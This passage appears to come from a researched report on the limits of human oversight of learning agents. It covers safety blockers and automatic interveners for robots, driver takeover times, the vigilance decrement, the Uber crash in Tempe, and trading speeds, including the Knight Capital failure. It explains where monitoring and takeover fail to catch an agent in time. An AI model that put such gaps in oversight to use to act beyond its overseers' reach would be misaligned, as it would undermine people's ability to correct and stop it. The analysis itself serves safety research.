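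The instructor can drive off the road as often as necessary, which avoids the problem that a careful agent supplies too few catastrophes to learn from. The results were only moderately good, even though the car drove at a steady 50 km/h with no other traffic. Early in training, the safety network and its driver reduced accidents from 67 to 47 per 15,000 frames. In the last and longest period, they reduced the rate from 44.5 to 23.3. Over all 120 training periods, there were about 3,400 accidents instead of 6,200.

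The safety network evaluates the car's current situation but not its next action, so it might not intervene until the car is already in danger. The second policy then has to steer the car back to safety, and the published figures don't separate missed dangers from failed recoveries.

*SafeExplorer* (2026) reports that the controller that took over failed in 0.21% and 8.72% of recovery attempts on two simulated walking bodies, and in at most 2.96% on a four-legged robot. At 8.72%, about one rescue in eleven fails even if the detector never misses a danger. The controller also has to fall in order to learn, so the method moves falls to a simulator or test rig, where they do less harm, but does not eliminate them.

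Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, changed the agent that supplies the examples. Their agent first learns a model that predicts the next state and reward. It then generates random sequences of actions, uses the model to estimate the reward from each, and takes the first action of the best sequence. Its successful runs give a model-free agent a head start. A person blocks unsafe actions for up to 1,000 steps, after which a Blocker takes over.

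The experiments used two small grid worlds. The learner had to avoid fire in one and water in the other, called Island Navigation. The table shows the number of catastrophes during training.

| Agent | Grid with fire | Island Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 162 | 188 |
| Model-free, with Blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Model-based start | 49 | 100 |
| Model-based start, with Blocker | 7 | 22 |

The model-based start reduced catastrophes even without a Blocker, because the agent learned its task sooner and had less time to cause them. It also produced a better Blocker from the same amount of human work. This is a little surprising, since a more competent agent should attempt fewer catastrophes and so provide fewer examples. Prakash and colleagues think the agent provided a better range of situations. The grids were also so small that the agent was always close to danger.

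The most useful result for anyone who wants to rely on a Blocker is that 22 catastrophes occurred in Island Navigation even though the Blocker had caught 100% of the dangerous actions in held-out examples. The Blocker trained alongside the model-free agent had caught 96%, yet it reduced catastrophes by only about a sixth, from 188 to 157. That comparison is rough because the agents may have made different numbers of attempts, but a high score on held-out data clearly did not carry over to the agent's later behaviour. The reported figures also imply that the Blocker with the perfect catch rate stopped about a fifth of the safe actions in its test.

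### Programs that correct a stalled robot

More recent systems for robot arms take over a different part of the overseer's work. *UniIntervene*, from June 2026, looks for a robot that has stopped making progress. It estimates how close the robot is to finishing, as a number $V_t$ between 0 and 1, and compares each step's gain $\Delta V$ with an expected gain $\epsilon$:

$$R_t = (1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma_r^{\,i}\,\big[\epsilon-\Delta V_{t-i}\big]$$

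The sum covers the shortfalls over the last $K$ steps, with older ones counting for less, and the factor $1-V_t$ reduces the result near the end of the task. When $R_t$ stays high, the program searches a memory of past interventions for a similar difficulty, picks a good position that the robot reached afterwards, and steers the robot towards it.

On five tasks, including inserting a memory card and folding a towel, people controlled 14.6% of the training steps, compared with 34.3% under HIL-SERL. This is the reported 57% reduction in human interventions. Average success rose from 81% to 88%. With 20 tests per task, that is seven more successes in 100 tests, which could be due to chance.

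This probably automates much of what operators do, since the people Teegavarapu and colleagues observed also tended to step in when progress stalled. But $R_t$ doesn't measure danger. If a robot gains value at the expected rate while its elbow moves towards somebody's hand, $R_t$ stays near zero. *UniIntervene* acknowledges this limit. It targets attempts that are safe but unproductive, and leaves rare, unsafe and unfamiliar failures to people.

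*UniIntervene++*, from October 2026, goes further by learning during training which of three controllers should steer: the agent's own policy, one that moves the arm back towards a recorded demonstration, or one that follows a program of basic movements such as reaching and gripping. Using either of the two helpers incurs a small penalty, and the system regularly makes the agent work alone to measure how much it has learned. In a ring-transfer task, the agent's own share of control grew from 36% to 91% during training.

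Average success over five tasks was 89.67%, compared with 83.67% for both HIL-SERL and the earlier *UniIntervene*. *UniIntervene* had previously outperformed HIL-SERL, but it did not on this somewhat different set of tasks. People controlled only 0.77% of the steps, but automated help was still heavy, with some form of intervention active in 56% of all steps. A simpler system by Liu et al. steers the arm back whenever it strays more than two centimetres from a single demonstration. In the same comparison, the arm once closed its gripper without grasping the ring, then returned to the recorded path and moved to the target without the ring.

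Steering for 0.77% of a two-hour training run takes less than a minute. According to *UniIntervene++*, people mostly took over early in training, when the inexperienced agent entered unsafe states. The program had therefore taken on the routine corrections and left most of the dangerous moments to the person, who still has to be there to recognise them.

### Fewer interventions or fewer accidents?

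*UniIntervene* and *UniIntervene++* report successful attempts and the share of steps under human control, but not how many serious harms they prevented. The share under human control can fall because the robot behaves better, because a program steers in the person's place, or because the person tolerates more before stepping in. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that intervention rates are also very sensitive to the chosen threshold. Even the human baseline varied between tests run by the same research group. When wiping a whiteboard, HIL-SERL needed human control for 30.5% of steps in June and 63.1% in October. The operators may have stepped in more readily the second time.

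Interventions also hide what they prevent. If a person stops a robot that is reaching past a cup, nobody finds out whether it would have knocked the cup over. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) deals with this by counting such episodes as unresolved. If $k$ of $n$ episodes end in known harm and $m$ end unresolved after an intervention, the rate at which the robot would cause harm on its own lies between

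$$\frac{k}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{k+m}{n}$$

With 2 known harms and 30 interventions in 200 episodes, the rate of harm without interventions is between 1% and 16%, depending on how many of the interrupted episodes would have ended in harm. Fewer interventions would narrow this range, but a program that replaces the overseer leaves the same uncertainty, because its interventions also cut episodes short.

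A robot can break something and still complete its task, so its success rate doesn't measure safety. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a set of safety tests for robot arms, therefore counts "unsafe success" separately and also records irreversible violations.

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) is one of a few studies that count the harm itself, in this case failures that a person has to put right, such as broken glass or an object pushed out of reach. Before each action, a learned model looks a few steps ahead and adds up the predicted chances of failure. If the total exceeds a limit, a recovery policy takes over. In real-world training, this reduced such failures by 73.1% on average and improved performance by 11.3%. Both the model and the recovery policy learn from recorded demonstrations and stay fixed while the agent keeps learning, so they are vulnerable to distribution shift, as the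 Blocker was. In *UniIntervene*'s tests, this method had a lower success rate than HIL-SERL, but the paper did not report how much damage either one caused.

*WAtcher* (2026) includes a control that most of these studies lack. Its monitor rejects planned movements of a simulated robot, and the researchers also tested rejecting movements at random, equally often. Random rejection hardly helped, reducing the share of trials with a hazard from 21.3% to 18.8% in the simpler setting, so the monitor's benefit came from rejecting the right movements. In 400 further trials, a geometric check with exact data about the scene prevented most collisions, but it reduced the number of cases in which an object lost its support only from 56 to 49. The learned monitor reduced it to 25.

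## How fast can a person notice and take over?

Programs that correct robots still leave most of the dangerous moments to a person, who then has to be quick enough to deal with them. A takeover prevents harm only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{system}} < t_{\text{left}}$$

The first three terms are the times a person needs to notice the problem, choose a response and carry it out. The fourth is the delay in the equipment, such as a slow video link or brakes that take a moment to engage. On the right, $t_{\text{left}}$ runs from the first visible sign of trouble to the last moment when the harm can still be prevented, which comes before the harm occurs. A car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road needs about 14 metres to brake to a stop, which is the distance it covers in one second at that speed. If a pedestrian comes into view three seconds ahead of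 the car, the driver therefore has two seconds to start braking.

The agent keeps acting in the meantime. If it takes one action every $\Delta t$ seconds, the number of actions it completes during one takeover is

$$n = \frac{t_{\text{takeover}}}{\Delta t}$$

where $t_{\text{takeover}}$ is the whole left side of the condition above. A car that acts ten times a second completes 27 actions in a takeover of 2.7 seconds, and at 50 km/h it travels about 38 metres. An operator who already has a hand on the controller of a robot arm might need only one second. At ten actions a second, the arm completes ten actions in that time, and a gripper moving at 20 centimetres a second travels 20 centimetres. This is harmless over an empty table but not if somebody's hand is 10 centimetres away.

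The delay also makes it harder for the agent to learn from the takeover. RLIF penalises the step just before the person takes over, but if the driver took 27 steps to react, the mistake came 27 steps earlier. With the Twizy's discount factor of 0.9, only $0.9^{27}$, or about 6%, of the penalty carries back that far. *Let's Do the Time Warp Again* (Burn, Crabbe and Hwa, 2021) describes an older method, TAMER, that accounts for human reaction time when matching a person's feedback to a step.

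### How long drivers take

A person watching for a light can press a button about a quarter of a second after it comes on. Taking over an automated car takes much longer, because the driver also has to understand the situation and choose what to do. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. Takeover time ran from a takeover request, or from a visible critical event, to the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

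The studies reported 520 average times, one for each group and condition. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of this spread comes from differences between the tasks. Drivers who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, while drivers who were given a 60-second countdown took nearly 20. People take longer when they have more time, averaging 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 in situations with little urgency.

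To separate the influences on takeover time, Zhang and colleagues fitted a model of the form

$$\ln(t_{\text{takeover}}) = a + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots$$

where each $x$ is 1 if a condition applies and 0 if it does not. Adding logarithms multiplies the times, so each condition lengthens or shortens the takeover by a fixed percentage. In the baseline, the situation is urgent, the driver hears the request while doing something visual with free hands, and no other traffic affects the decision.

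| Situation | Estimated average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s |
| No audible request | 2.66 s |
| Driver holding a device | 2.71 s |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 s |
| All three changes together | 4.02 s |

The last row follows from multiplying the three effects. It assumes that they do not influence one another, which the model takes for granted.

Practice helps too. Drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, so their averages probably underestimate how long a person would take after watching a competent agent for weeks without having to step in.

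Average response times are also a poor guide to accident risk, which depends on the slowest responses. In one experiment, young drivers who were talking on the phone in dense traffic took 3.66 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.24. Researchers often allow 7 seconds for a takeover, nearly double that average. If the drivers' times follow a log-normal distribution, which is common for measurements with a long tail of high values, one driver in 20 needs more than 6 seconds and one in 60 needs more than 7.

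The real spread may be wider, since studies leave people who never react out of their averages. Nearly all the studies used driving simulators, in which nobody can be hurt. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) compared these results with 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the overall average was 1.14 seconds. Drivers in real cars may react faster because the danger is real, but differences in the situations could also explain the gap.

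Even a quick first response does not mean that the driver has the car under control. Studies often stop the clock when the steering wheel has turned by two degrees or the brake pedal has moved by a tenth of its range. The driver still has to complete the manoeuvre, so Liang and colleagues define the time a car should allow as

$$\text{time budget} = \text{takeover time} + \text{buffer}$$

Across the experiments compared, the recommended time budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to begin a takeover, and the average buffer was 6.00 seconds, so they needed more than twice as long to finish a takeover comfortably as to begin one.

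Most of these drivers also had an advantage over someone supervising a learning agent, because the car issued a request when they needed to take over. Drivers who received a request responded on average 0.58 seconds sooner than drivers who had to notice the event themselves. Someone supervising a learning agent usually has to notice the problem without a request, possibly after hours in which nothing went wrong.

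### Why quiet watching makes people slower

During the Second World War, British radar operators had to watch their screens for hours to catch faint, rare signals. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem with a blank clock face whose pointer moved in small, regular steps and occasionally made a double step. People watched it for two hours and reported the double steps. Mackworth's results, published in 1948, showed that they missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

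Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in a 2008 review that vigilance is hard mental work and stressful, so an overseer's lapses need not come from boredom or laziness. Prolonged passive monitoring can also tire people without making them sleepy, so checking that an overseer's eyes are open is not enough to rule out fatigue.

Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial control rooms. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch for failures and do the rest. The operator loses practice, yet has to take over when the process behaves abnormally, which is when the task demands the most skill. Bainbridge also cited vigilance research showing that even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for long when very little happens.

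As a learning agent improves, its overseer gets worse at catching errors because they come to expect none. Suppose a new agent makes one dangerous error an hour and the overseer misses 2% of them. After training, the agent makes only one in 100 hours, but the overseer misses 40%. Missed errors fall from one every 50 hours to one every 250. In this invented example, a hundredfold drop in the agent's errors makes the agent and overseer together only five times safer.

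### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and a trained operator sat behind the wheel. The car was running a fixed software release and not learning by reinforcement, but the operator had the same job as someone supervising a learner on the road. She had to watch the car and take over when it made a mistake.

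*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 71 km/h | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
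| 3.9 | Leaves a bend, 74 metres from the point of impact | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies the pedestrian as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
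| 0.02 | Hands over control | Begins to steer |
| 0 | Hits the pedestrian at 63 km/h | |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. She had begun to steer within about a second of looking up, which is fast compared with reactions in the takeover studies, but she noticed the danger too late for any reaction to prevent the crash.

By the NTSB's cautious estimate, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. At the braking force the police considered possible on that road, the car needed about 21 metres to stop. It covered that distance in 1.1 seconds at full speed, so the operator had to brake at least that long before impact to avoid the collision, although later braking would still have made it less severe. An attentive operator would probably have stopped in time, with perhaps a second or two to spare.

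The car's response left the operator no time to take over. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second so that false alarms would not make it brake violently. If the car could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limits after that second, it would only slow down gradually and sound an alarm. The design relied on the operator to act during that second, but gave her no signal that it had begun. Even an alarm 1.2 seconds before impact would have left her only a tenth of a second to start braking.

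Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency brakes while Uber's self-driving system was in control, because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Volvo's automatic brakes avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

The operator's misconduct only partly explains the crash. She was streaming a television programme, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving with her eyes turned down towards her phone. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. But she had also completed three weeks of training, driven this route 73 times in automated mode and received an award for her performance. The NTSB attributed her distraction to *automation complacency*, in which people monitor a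 system less carefully because it rarely fails. It found consistent evidence in the research that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

Uber had made the job harder five months earlier by cutting the crew from two operators to one, who then had to report unusual events on a tablet as well as watch the road. A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. When Uber resumed testing, it put a second person back in the car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. These measures help keep the operator's eyes on the road but can't guarantee that the operator is paying attention.

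### From cooling plants to plasma

Even a perfectly attentive person is too slow for some tasks. The table compares five control systems by the time between their actions. The robot arm example comes from *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The cooling figures come from DeepMind's 2018 account of its work in Google's data centres, and the drone figures from the racing system that Kaufmann and colleagues described in 2023. The plasma figures come from a 2022 experiment by Degrave and colleagues on a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnets.

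| Task | Time between actions | Actions during one second of human delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre cooling | 5 minutes | 0.003 | DeepMind |
| Car on the Tianjin campus | 0.1 s | 10 | *From Learning to Mastery* |
| Robot arm | 0.05 s | 20 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Racing drone | about 0.01 s | about 100 | Kaufmann and colleagues |
| Plasma in a tokamak | 0.0001 s | 10,000 | Degrave and colleagues |

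A person can review each action of the cooling system with several minutes to spare before the next. Judging one second of the tokamak's operation would take a person more than two hours at 0.8 seconds per observation, the time measured in Pong. Some trading programs act even faster.

Whether a person can take over in time depends on how soon harm becomes unavoidable, not only on the interval between the learner's actions. A robot arm may act 20 times a second but move so slowly that a person has plenty of time to stop it. A drone racing towards a gate leaves much less time, whatever its decision interval. Kaufmann and colleagues put the delay between seeing and steering at about 0.22 seconds for expert human pilots and 0.04 seconds for their drone. A person supervising the drone would take longer to react than a pilot already flying one, because they would also have to decide that it was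 making a mistake.

The racing drone and the plasma controller learned in simulators, so nobody had to catch their early mistakes. This avoids the problem of slow human reactions during training, as long as the simulator is accurate enough.

### Slowing or rewinding the environment

Where developers control the speed of the environment, they can slow it until a person can keep up. HIRL's overseers did this during the first hours of each Atari game. The agent then gathers experience more slowly. If it could act ten times a second but a person needs 0.8 seconds to judge each action, the same amount of practice takes eight times as long.

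Saunders and colleagues warn that this slowdown could make learning too slow for HIRL to work even on a computer. They rule out the method for real tasks that are inherently fast. For example, a learner that drives a car round a bend at an eighth of full speed cannot learn how the car handles at full speed.

A person can also pause the environment and return to an earlier state. Burn and colleagues built a system called Time Warp for the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog must cross a busy road and a river. The teacher watches the agent learn, pauses the game when something goes wrong, and steps back through up to 50 earlier states. The teacher then restores the game to the decisive moment and takes control. Rewinding makes up for slow reactions and lets the teacher correct errors that become visible only later.

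In one experiment, 49 students each taught an agent for at most ten minutes. These agents learned better policies in less time than agents without help, and did about as well as agents taught by programs that had already learned the game. However, the teachers still couldn't keep up with the game once they had taken control. Whenever they pressed nothing, the system recorded "do nothing" as their advice, so a person who hesitated could teach the agent to stand still.

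Rewinding also requires an environment that can be restored exactly. The frog can start again from a point before its death. A developer can restore a computer file from a backup, but can't undo breaking a vase or sending a message that somebody has already read.

### Keeping away from danger

In the physical world, the overseer can gain time by keeping the agent far from anything it could harm. If a car moves at speed $v$, the overseer needs $t_{\text{takeover}}$ to respond and the brakes slow the car at a rate $a$, the car has to stay at least this far from any obstacle:

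$$d = v\,t_{\text{takeover}} + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the person acts plus its braking distance. With an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds and brakes that slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, the car needs about 51 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 27 metres from 30 km/h. If the person takes six seconds, the car needs 97 metres from 50 km/h. At that speed, human delay accounts for most of the distance even with the average takeover time, so better brakes help much less than a faster response or a slower car.

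Such margins are possible on an empty test track but not on a city street. They also limit what the agent can learn. A robot that must stay 20 centimetres from every object cannot practise putting a plug into a socket, and a car that never comes near other vehicles will not learn to merge into traffic. If the agent later has to work close to danger, it will have no experience of doing so, and the overseer will have had little practice in stopping it.

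An agent that starts by imitating a person can get some of the same protection without a fixed distance. Saunders and colleagues think this helps when the person knows a policy that performs well, is easy to learn and avoids dangerous situations.

### Warning the person early

Warning the person sooner would also gain time, but the warning can't come before the car's sensors detect the problem. The long-range radar on Uber's test car reached up to 180 metres, which gives about nine seconds at 72 km/h and 5.4 seconds at 120 km/h. The average takeover time and buffer in the experiments compared by Liang and colleagues add up to 8.65 seconds. If the system had understood everything it detected, the radar could therefore have provided enough warning in the city but not on a motorway.

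Liang and colleagues found that takeovers go better when drivers get more time than they need, but that the benefit fades and can reverse if the warning comes much too early. Drivers may see nothing wrong, take the warning for a false alarm and ignore it. The right warning time also depends on speed. In one study, seven seconds suited a car travelling at 100 to 130 km/h but was too long at 80 km/h.

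Liang and colleagues therefore favour warnings adapted to the driver and the situation. The car would predict how long the driver needs to take over, perhaps from where they are looking and whether their hands are free, and add a buffer. A distracted driver could then get more time than an alert one. The system would also have to predict slow responses well, and a driver who has just lost concentration may look much like an attentive one.

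This kind of warning depends on the machine detecting its own problem, which Uber's car did only in the last 1.2 seconds. Jiang and colleagues avoid this requirement by showing a person what the robot is about to do. Their system, PHIL, plans 30 movements at a time for a robot arm. The operator wears a headset that displays the gripper's planned path as coloured lines in the real workspace, and takes over if the path looks wrong.

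At 20 actions a second, 30 movements cover 1.5 seconds. The robot makes a new plan after every ten movements, so just before an update the operator can see only one second ahead. This preview is useful to an operator who already has a finger on the hand controller's trigger, but it is shorter than the average takeover time in any of the driving situations that Zhang and colleagues modelled, so it would not help someone whose attention had wandered.

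Jiang and colleagues compared PHIL with HG-DAgger, in which the operator watches the robot and reacts without a preview, on four tasks, including folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer. With five corrected episodes for each method, average success was 70.3% with PHIL and 44.0% with HG-DAgger for one type of policy, and 76.9% and 57.8% for another. Robots trained on early corrections also made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements, because their operators had stepped in before the robots made errors that required recovery.

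These results measure task success, not accidents prevented. PHIL also learns to choose the operator's movement over the rejected plan, so its gain over HG-DAgger does not come from the preview alone. The preview shows where the gripper will go, but not what will happen to the objects around it. An operator can see that the arm will pass close to a glass, but must judge unaided whether it will knock the glass over.

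The robot also normally carries out only the first ten of its 30 planned movements before it replaces the rest, so an operator may step in to prevent something the robot would never have done. PHIL's policy learns by imitation and stays fixed while the operator makes corrections. A reinforcement learner that explores by adding random noise to its actions, as the Twizy did, would have to generate that noise in advance and include it in the preview, so that the robot makes the movement the operator approved.

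## Why does human supervision fail in fast algorithmic trading?

An agent that learns in a live stock market has to act at the market's speed, and its mistakes cost money from the first order. Developers can slow down a video game to give a human overseer time to intervene, but nobody can slow down a stock market for one participant. Other traders keep buying and selling while the overseer thinks. The overseer also can't undo a completed trade, because the other party is entitled to keep it.

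### Selling a large holding in pieces

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 100,000 shares today at about £10 each. Only a few buyers will pay the best price at any moment, so if the fund offers everything at once, it has to accept lower prices from others. It therefore sells in pieces, and an agent can learn how large each piece should be and when to sell it.

The agent's state consists of the number of shares left, the time left and any signals about where the price is heading. Its action is the number of shares $x_t$ to sell at step $t$. Its reward compares the price it receives, $p_t$, with the price at the start, $p_0$:

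$$r_t = x_t\,(p_t - p_0)$$

The agent's own sales push the price down. A simple model of this is

$$p_t = m_t - \eta x_t \qquad\quad m_{t+1} = m_t - \lambda x_t + \epsilon_t$$

where $m_t$ is the market price just before the sale, $\eta$ sets how much a sale lowers the price the agent gets for it, $\lambda$ sets how much of that effect remains afterwards, and $\epsilon_t$ covers everything else that moves the price.

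Suppose a fund wants to sell 100,000 shares, every 10,000 shares sold at once lower the price by one penny, and the price recovers before the next sale. Selling all 100,000 at once lowers the price by 10 pence and costs the fund £10,000. Ten sales of 10,000 cost £100 each, or £1,000 in total. Smaller sales would cost even less, but selling slowly exposes the fund to a fall in the market for longer. If part of the price drop lasts, each sale also lowers the price of all the later ones, so the agent has to plan the whole sequence, which is why the task suits reinforcement learning.

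Hudson River Trading's *Intern Spotlight* (2026) describes an internship project in which a reinforcement learner traded shares. The agent received forecasts of short-term price movements and had to trade towards a target position set by a longer-term forecast. On any one day, it could only buy or only sell a given share. The interns compared it with a handwritten rule that traded steadily while the forecast was favourable, waited while it was not, and traded everything that remained when time ran short. The learned policies earned more than the rule at every level of forecast accuracy tested, but they did not always reach the target.

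### Why developers might want to learn in the live market

The agent practised in a simulator built from historical market data. Such data only record how other traders responded to orders that were actually placed, so they can't show what those traders would have done if somebody had sold another 10,000 shares. Recorded traffic has the same weakness.

An agent that practises on a recording that doesn't react to its trades learns, in effect, that $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are zero. It will then sell everything when the price looks best, which would cost the pension fund £10,000. Designers can add a formula for the agent's effect on prices, but the agent then learns to trade against the formula, while real traders may notice a large seller and lower their bids or sell first. They may also change their habits after seeing the agent's pattern a few times.

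Live trading would reveal the real effect, but exploration costs money. Suppose the agent sells 10,000 shares on average but varies the size at random, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The average cost of a sale rises from $\eta x^2$ to

$$\eta\,(x^2 + \sigma^2)$$

because an oversized order loses more than an undersized one saves. If $\sigma$ is 5,000 shares, the average cost of a sale in the example rises from £100 to £125.

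The agent would also need many such sales, because random price movements hide most of what it is trying to learn. Suppose one selling method is better than another by £10 per order, while price movements during each order change the result by about £200 in either direction. The agent would have to try each method about 3,200 times for the difference to be twice its standard error.

This kind of noise was the main difficulty in the Hudson River Trading project, even in the simulator. One learning algorithm produced policies in which a small change in the state could cause a large change in the action, most likely because it had fitted chance patterns in the data. An overseer who sees such an agent behave sensibly in one situation therefore learns little about what it will do in a very similar one. A second algorithm, which learned only from freshly collected experience, produced smoother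 policies and higher profits.

Exploratory orders also change prices for everyone else. A bad order can give another investor a worse price and mislead other programs that treat the price as information.

### Millionths of a second

The fastest trading consists of races. A share often trades in several places, and its price tends to move with the prices of related assets. When a price changes in one market, offers elsewhere that still reflect the old price become too cheap or too expensive. Fast traders race to accept these stale offers, while the traders who made them race to cancel them.

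Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary market data record only the orders that succeed, so they don't show who lost a race. The researchers obtained every message between traders and the exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. The data contain 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015, according to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

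The researchers defined the length of a race as the time between the first message that succeeded and the first that failed. The table compares these lengths with the quarter of a second a person takes to press a button after a light comes on.

| Length of race | Microseconds (millionths of a second) | Races that fit end to end into 0.25 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Most common | 5–10 | 25,000–50,000 |
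| Median | 46 | 5,400 |
| Mean | 79 | 3,200 |
| 90th percentile | about 200 | 1,250 |

The mean race is shorter than the interval between two actions of the plasma controller, the fastest system in the earlier comparison. In about 4% of races, the message that arrived second won because of tiny random delays inside the exchange's computers. The study counted only races of up to 500 microseconds, which lowers the mean. But the data are from 2015, and firms have had more than a decade to get faster.

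Races are spread through the trading day. A share in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest British companies, had about 537 races a day, or about one a minute. A day's races in one share lasted 0.043 seconds in total, so one human reaction takes as long as nearly six days of them. Across the whole index, there were about 54,000 races a day, or almost two a second. At that rate, about five races would start and finish in the 2.7 seconds that a driver takes, on average, to take over.

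These races accounted for about 22% of the trading volume in FTSE 100 shares, and six firms won 82% of them. The data do not show whether the firms' programs had learned their strategies or followed handwritten rules, but a learner competing with them would have to act as fast.

### Approving each order

The overseer in HIRL's Pong experiment needed 0.8 seconds to judge each action, about 10,000 times as long as the average race between traders to take the same offer. By the time a person had approved an order, another trader would have taken the offer. The average race was worth only about £2, so the overseer would also be spending time on a small profit.

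A person who took 0.8 seconds to check an order would need 12 hours to check one order for each of the 54,000 daily races. The London market is open for eight and a half hours, so two people could keep up with the volume, but checking would still delay each order by at least 0.8 seconds.

Waiting can also be dangerous. If the agent has an offer in the market and the price moves, it needs to cancel the offer before somebody takes it at the old price. An overseer who delays the cancellation exposes the firm to the loss the agent was trying to avoid. The firm could exempt cancellations from review, but the overseer would still have no safe action to substitute when the agent needs to sell immediately.

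Even patient investors dislike trading delays. *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 2 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2023), a decision by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the country's markets, describes an example. In 2018, the US stock exchange Nasdaq introduced an order type for these investors that had to wait half a second before trading. Some users hesitated to place these orders in shares that usually traded faster than that, because they might miss good prices while they waited. In 2020, Nasdaq cut the wait to a hundredth of a second. Half a second was too long for customers whom Nasdaq regarded as less concerned with speed, yet a person needed more time than that to judge one move in Pong.

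### Watching the totals

An overseer who cannot approve orders can still watch totals, such as how many shares the program holds and how much money it has made or lost, and press a stop button if they look wrong. But a total changes only after the trades that make it up. If the overseer acts when the loss reaches a level $L$, and the fault loses $\ell$ per second, the loss when trading stops is

$$L + \ell\,t_{\text{takeover}}$$

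where $t_{\text{takeover}}$ is the time from the moment the loss reaches $L$ until the program stops.

The overseer can't set $L$ close to zero, because even profitable programs sometimes lose money. In the London data, about a fifth of the races were already unprofitable one second later. Suppose a firm's results ordinarily vary by $1 million during a day and the overseer acts at a loss of $3 million. A fault that loses $100,000 a second reaches that level in 30 seconds. If the overseer takes another ten seconds to stop the program, the loss grows to $4 million.

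The firm can keep losing money after it stops the program, because it still owns whatever the program bought and owes whatever the program sold without owning, and the prices of both keep moving.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order system. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the SEC, the US market regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of the findings.

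The fault lay in a program called SMARS, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight had written new code for a trading scheme that started that day. The code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In the days before the launch, a technician installed the new code on only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

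When customers' orders arrived with the switch on, the eighth server ran Power Peg. The function had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. The server therefore kept sending new orders for customers whose orders it had already filled.

SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or some 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

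Knight had received a warning before the market opened at 9:30 that morning. Starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named SMARS and contained the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. Their main monitoring tool, PMON, displayed positions only after the trades had gone through. It raised no alarms, did not show the limit for each account and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, which staff could not quickly tell apart.

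Knight had set a $2 million limit on that account, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so the account probably passed its limit within about a second of the fault taking full effect.

The staff had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and they looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. The trouble had begun the day that code went into use, so this was a reasonable step, but it made those servers run Power Peg as well.

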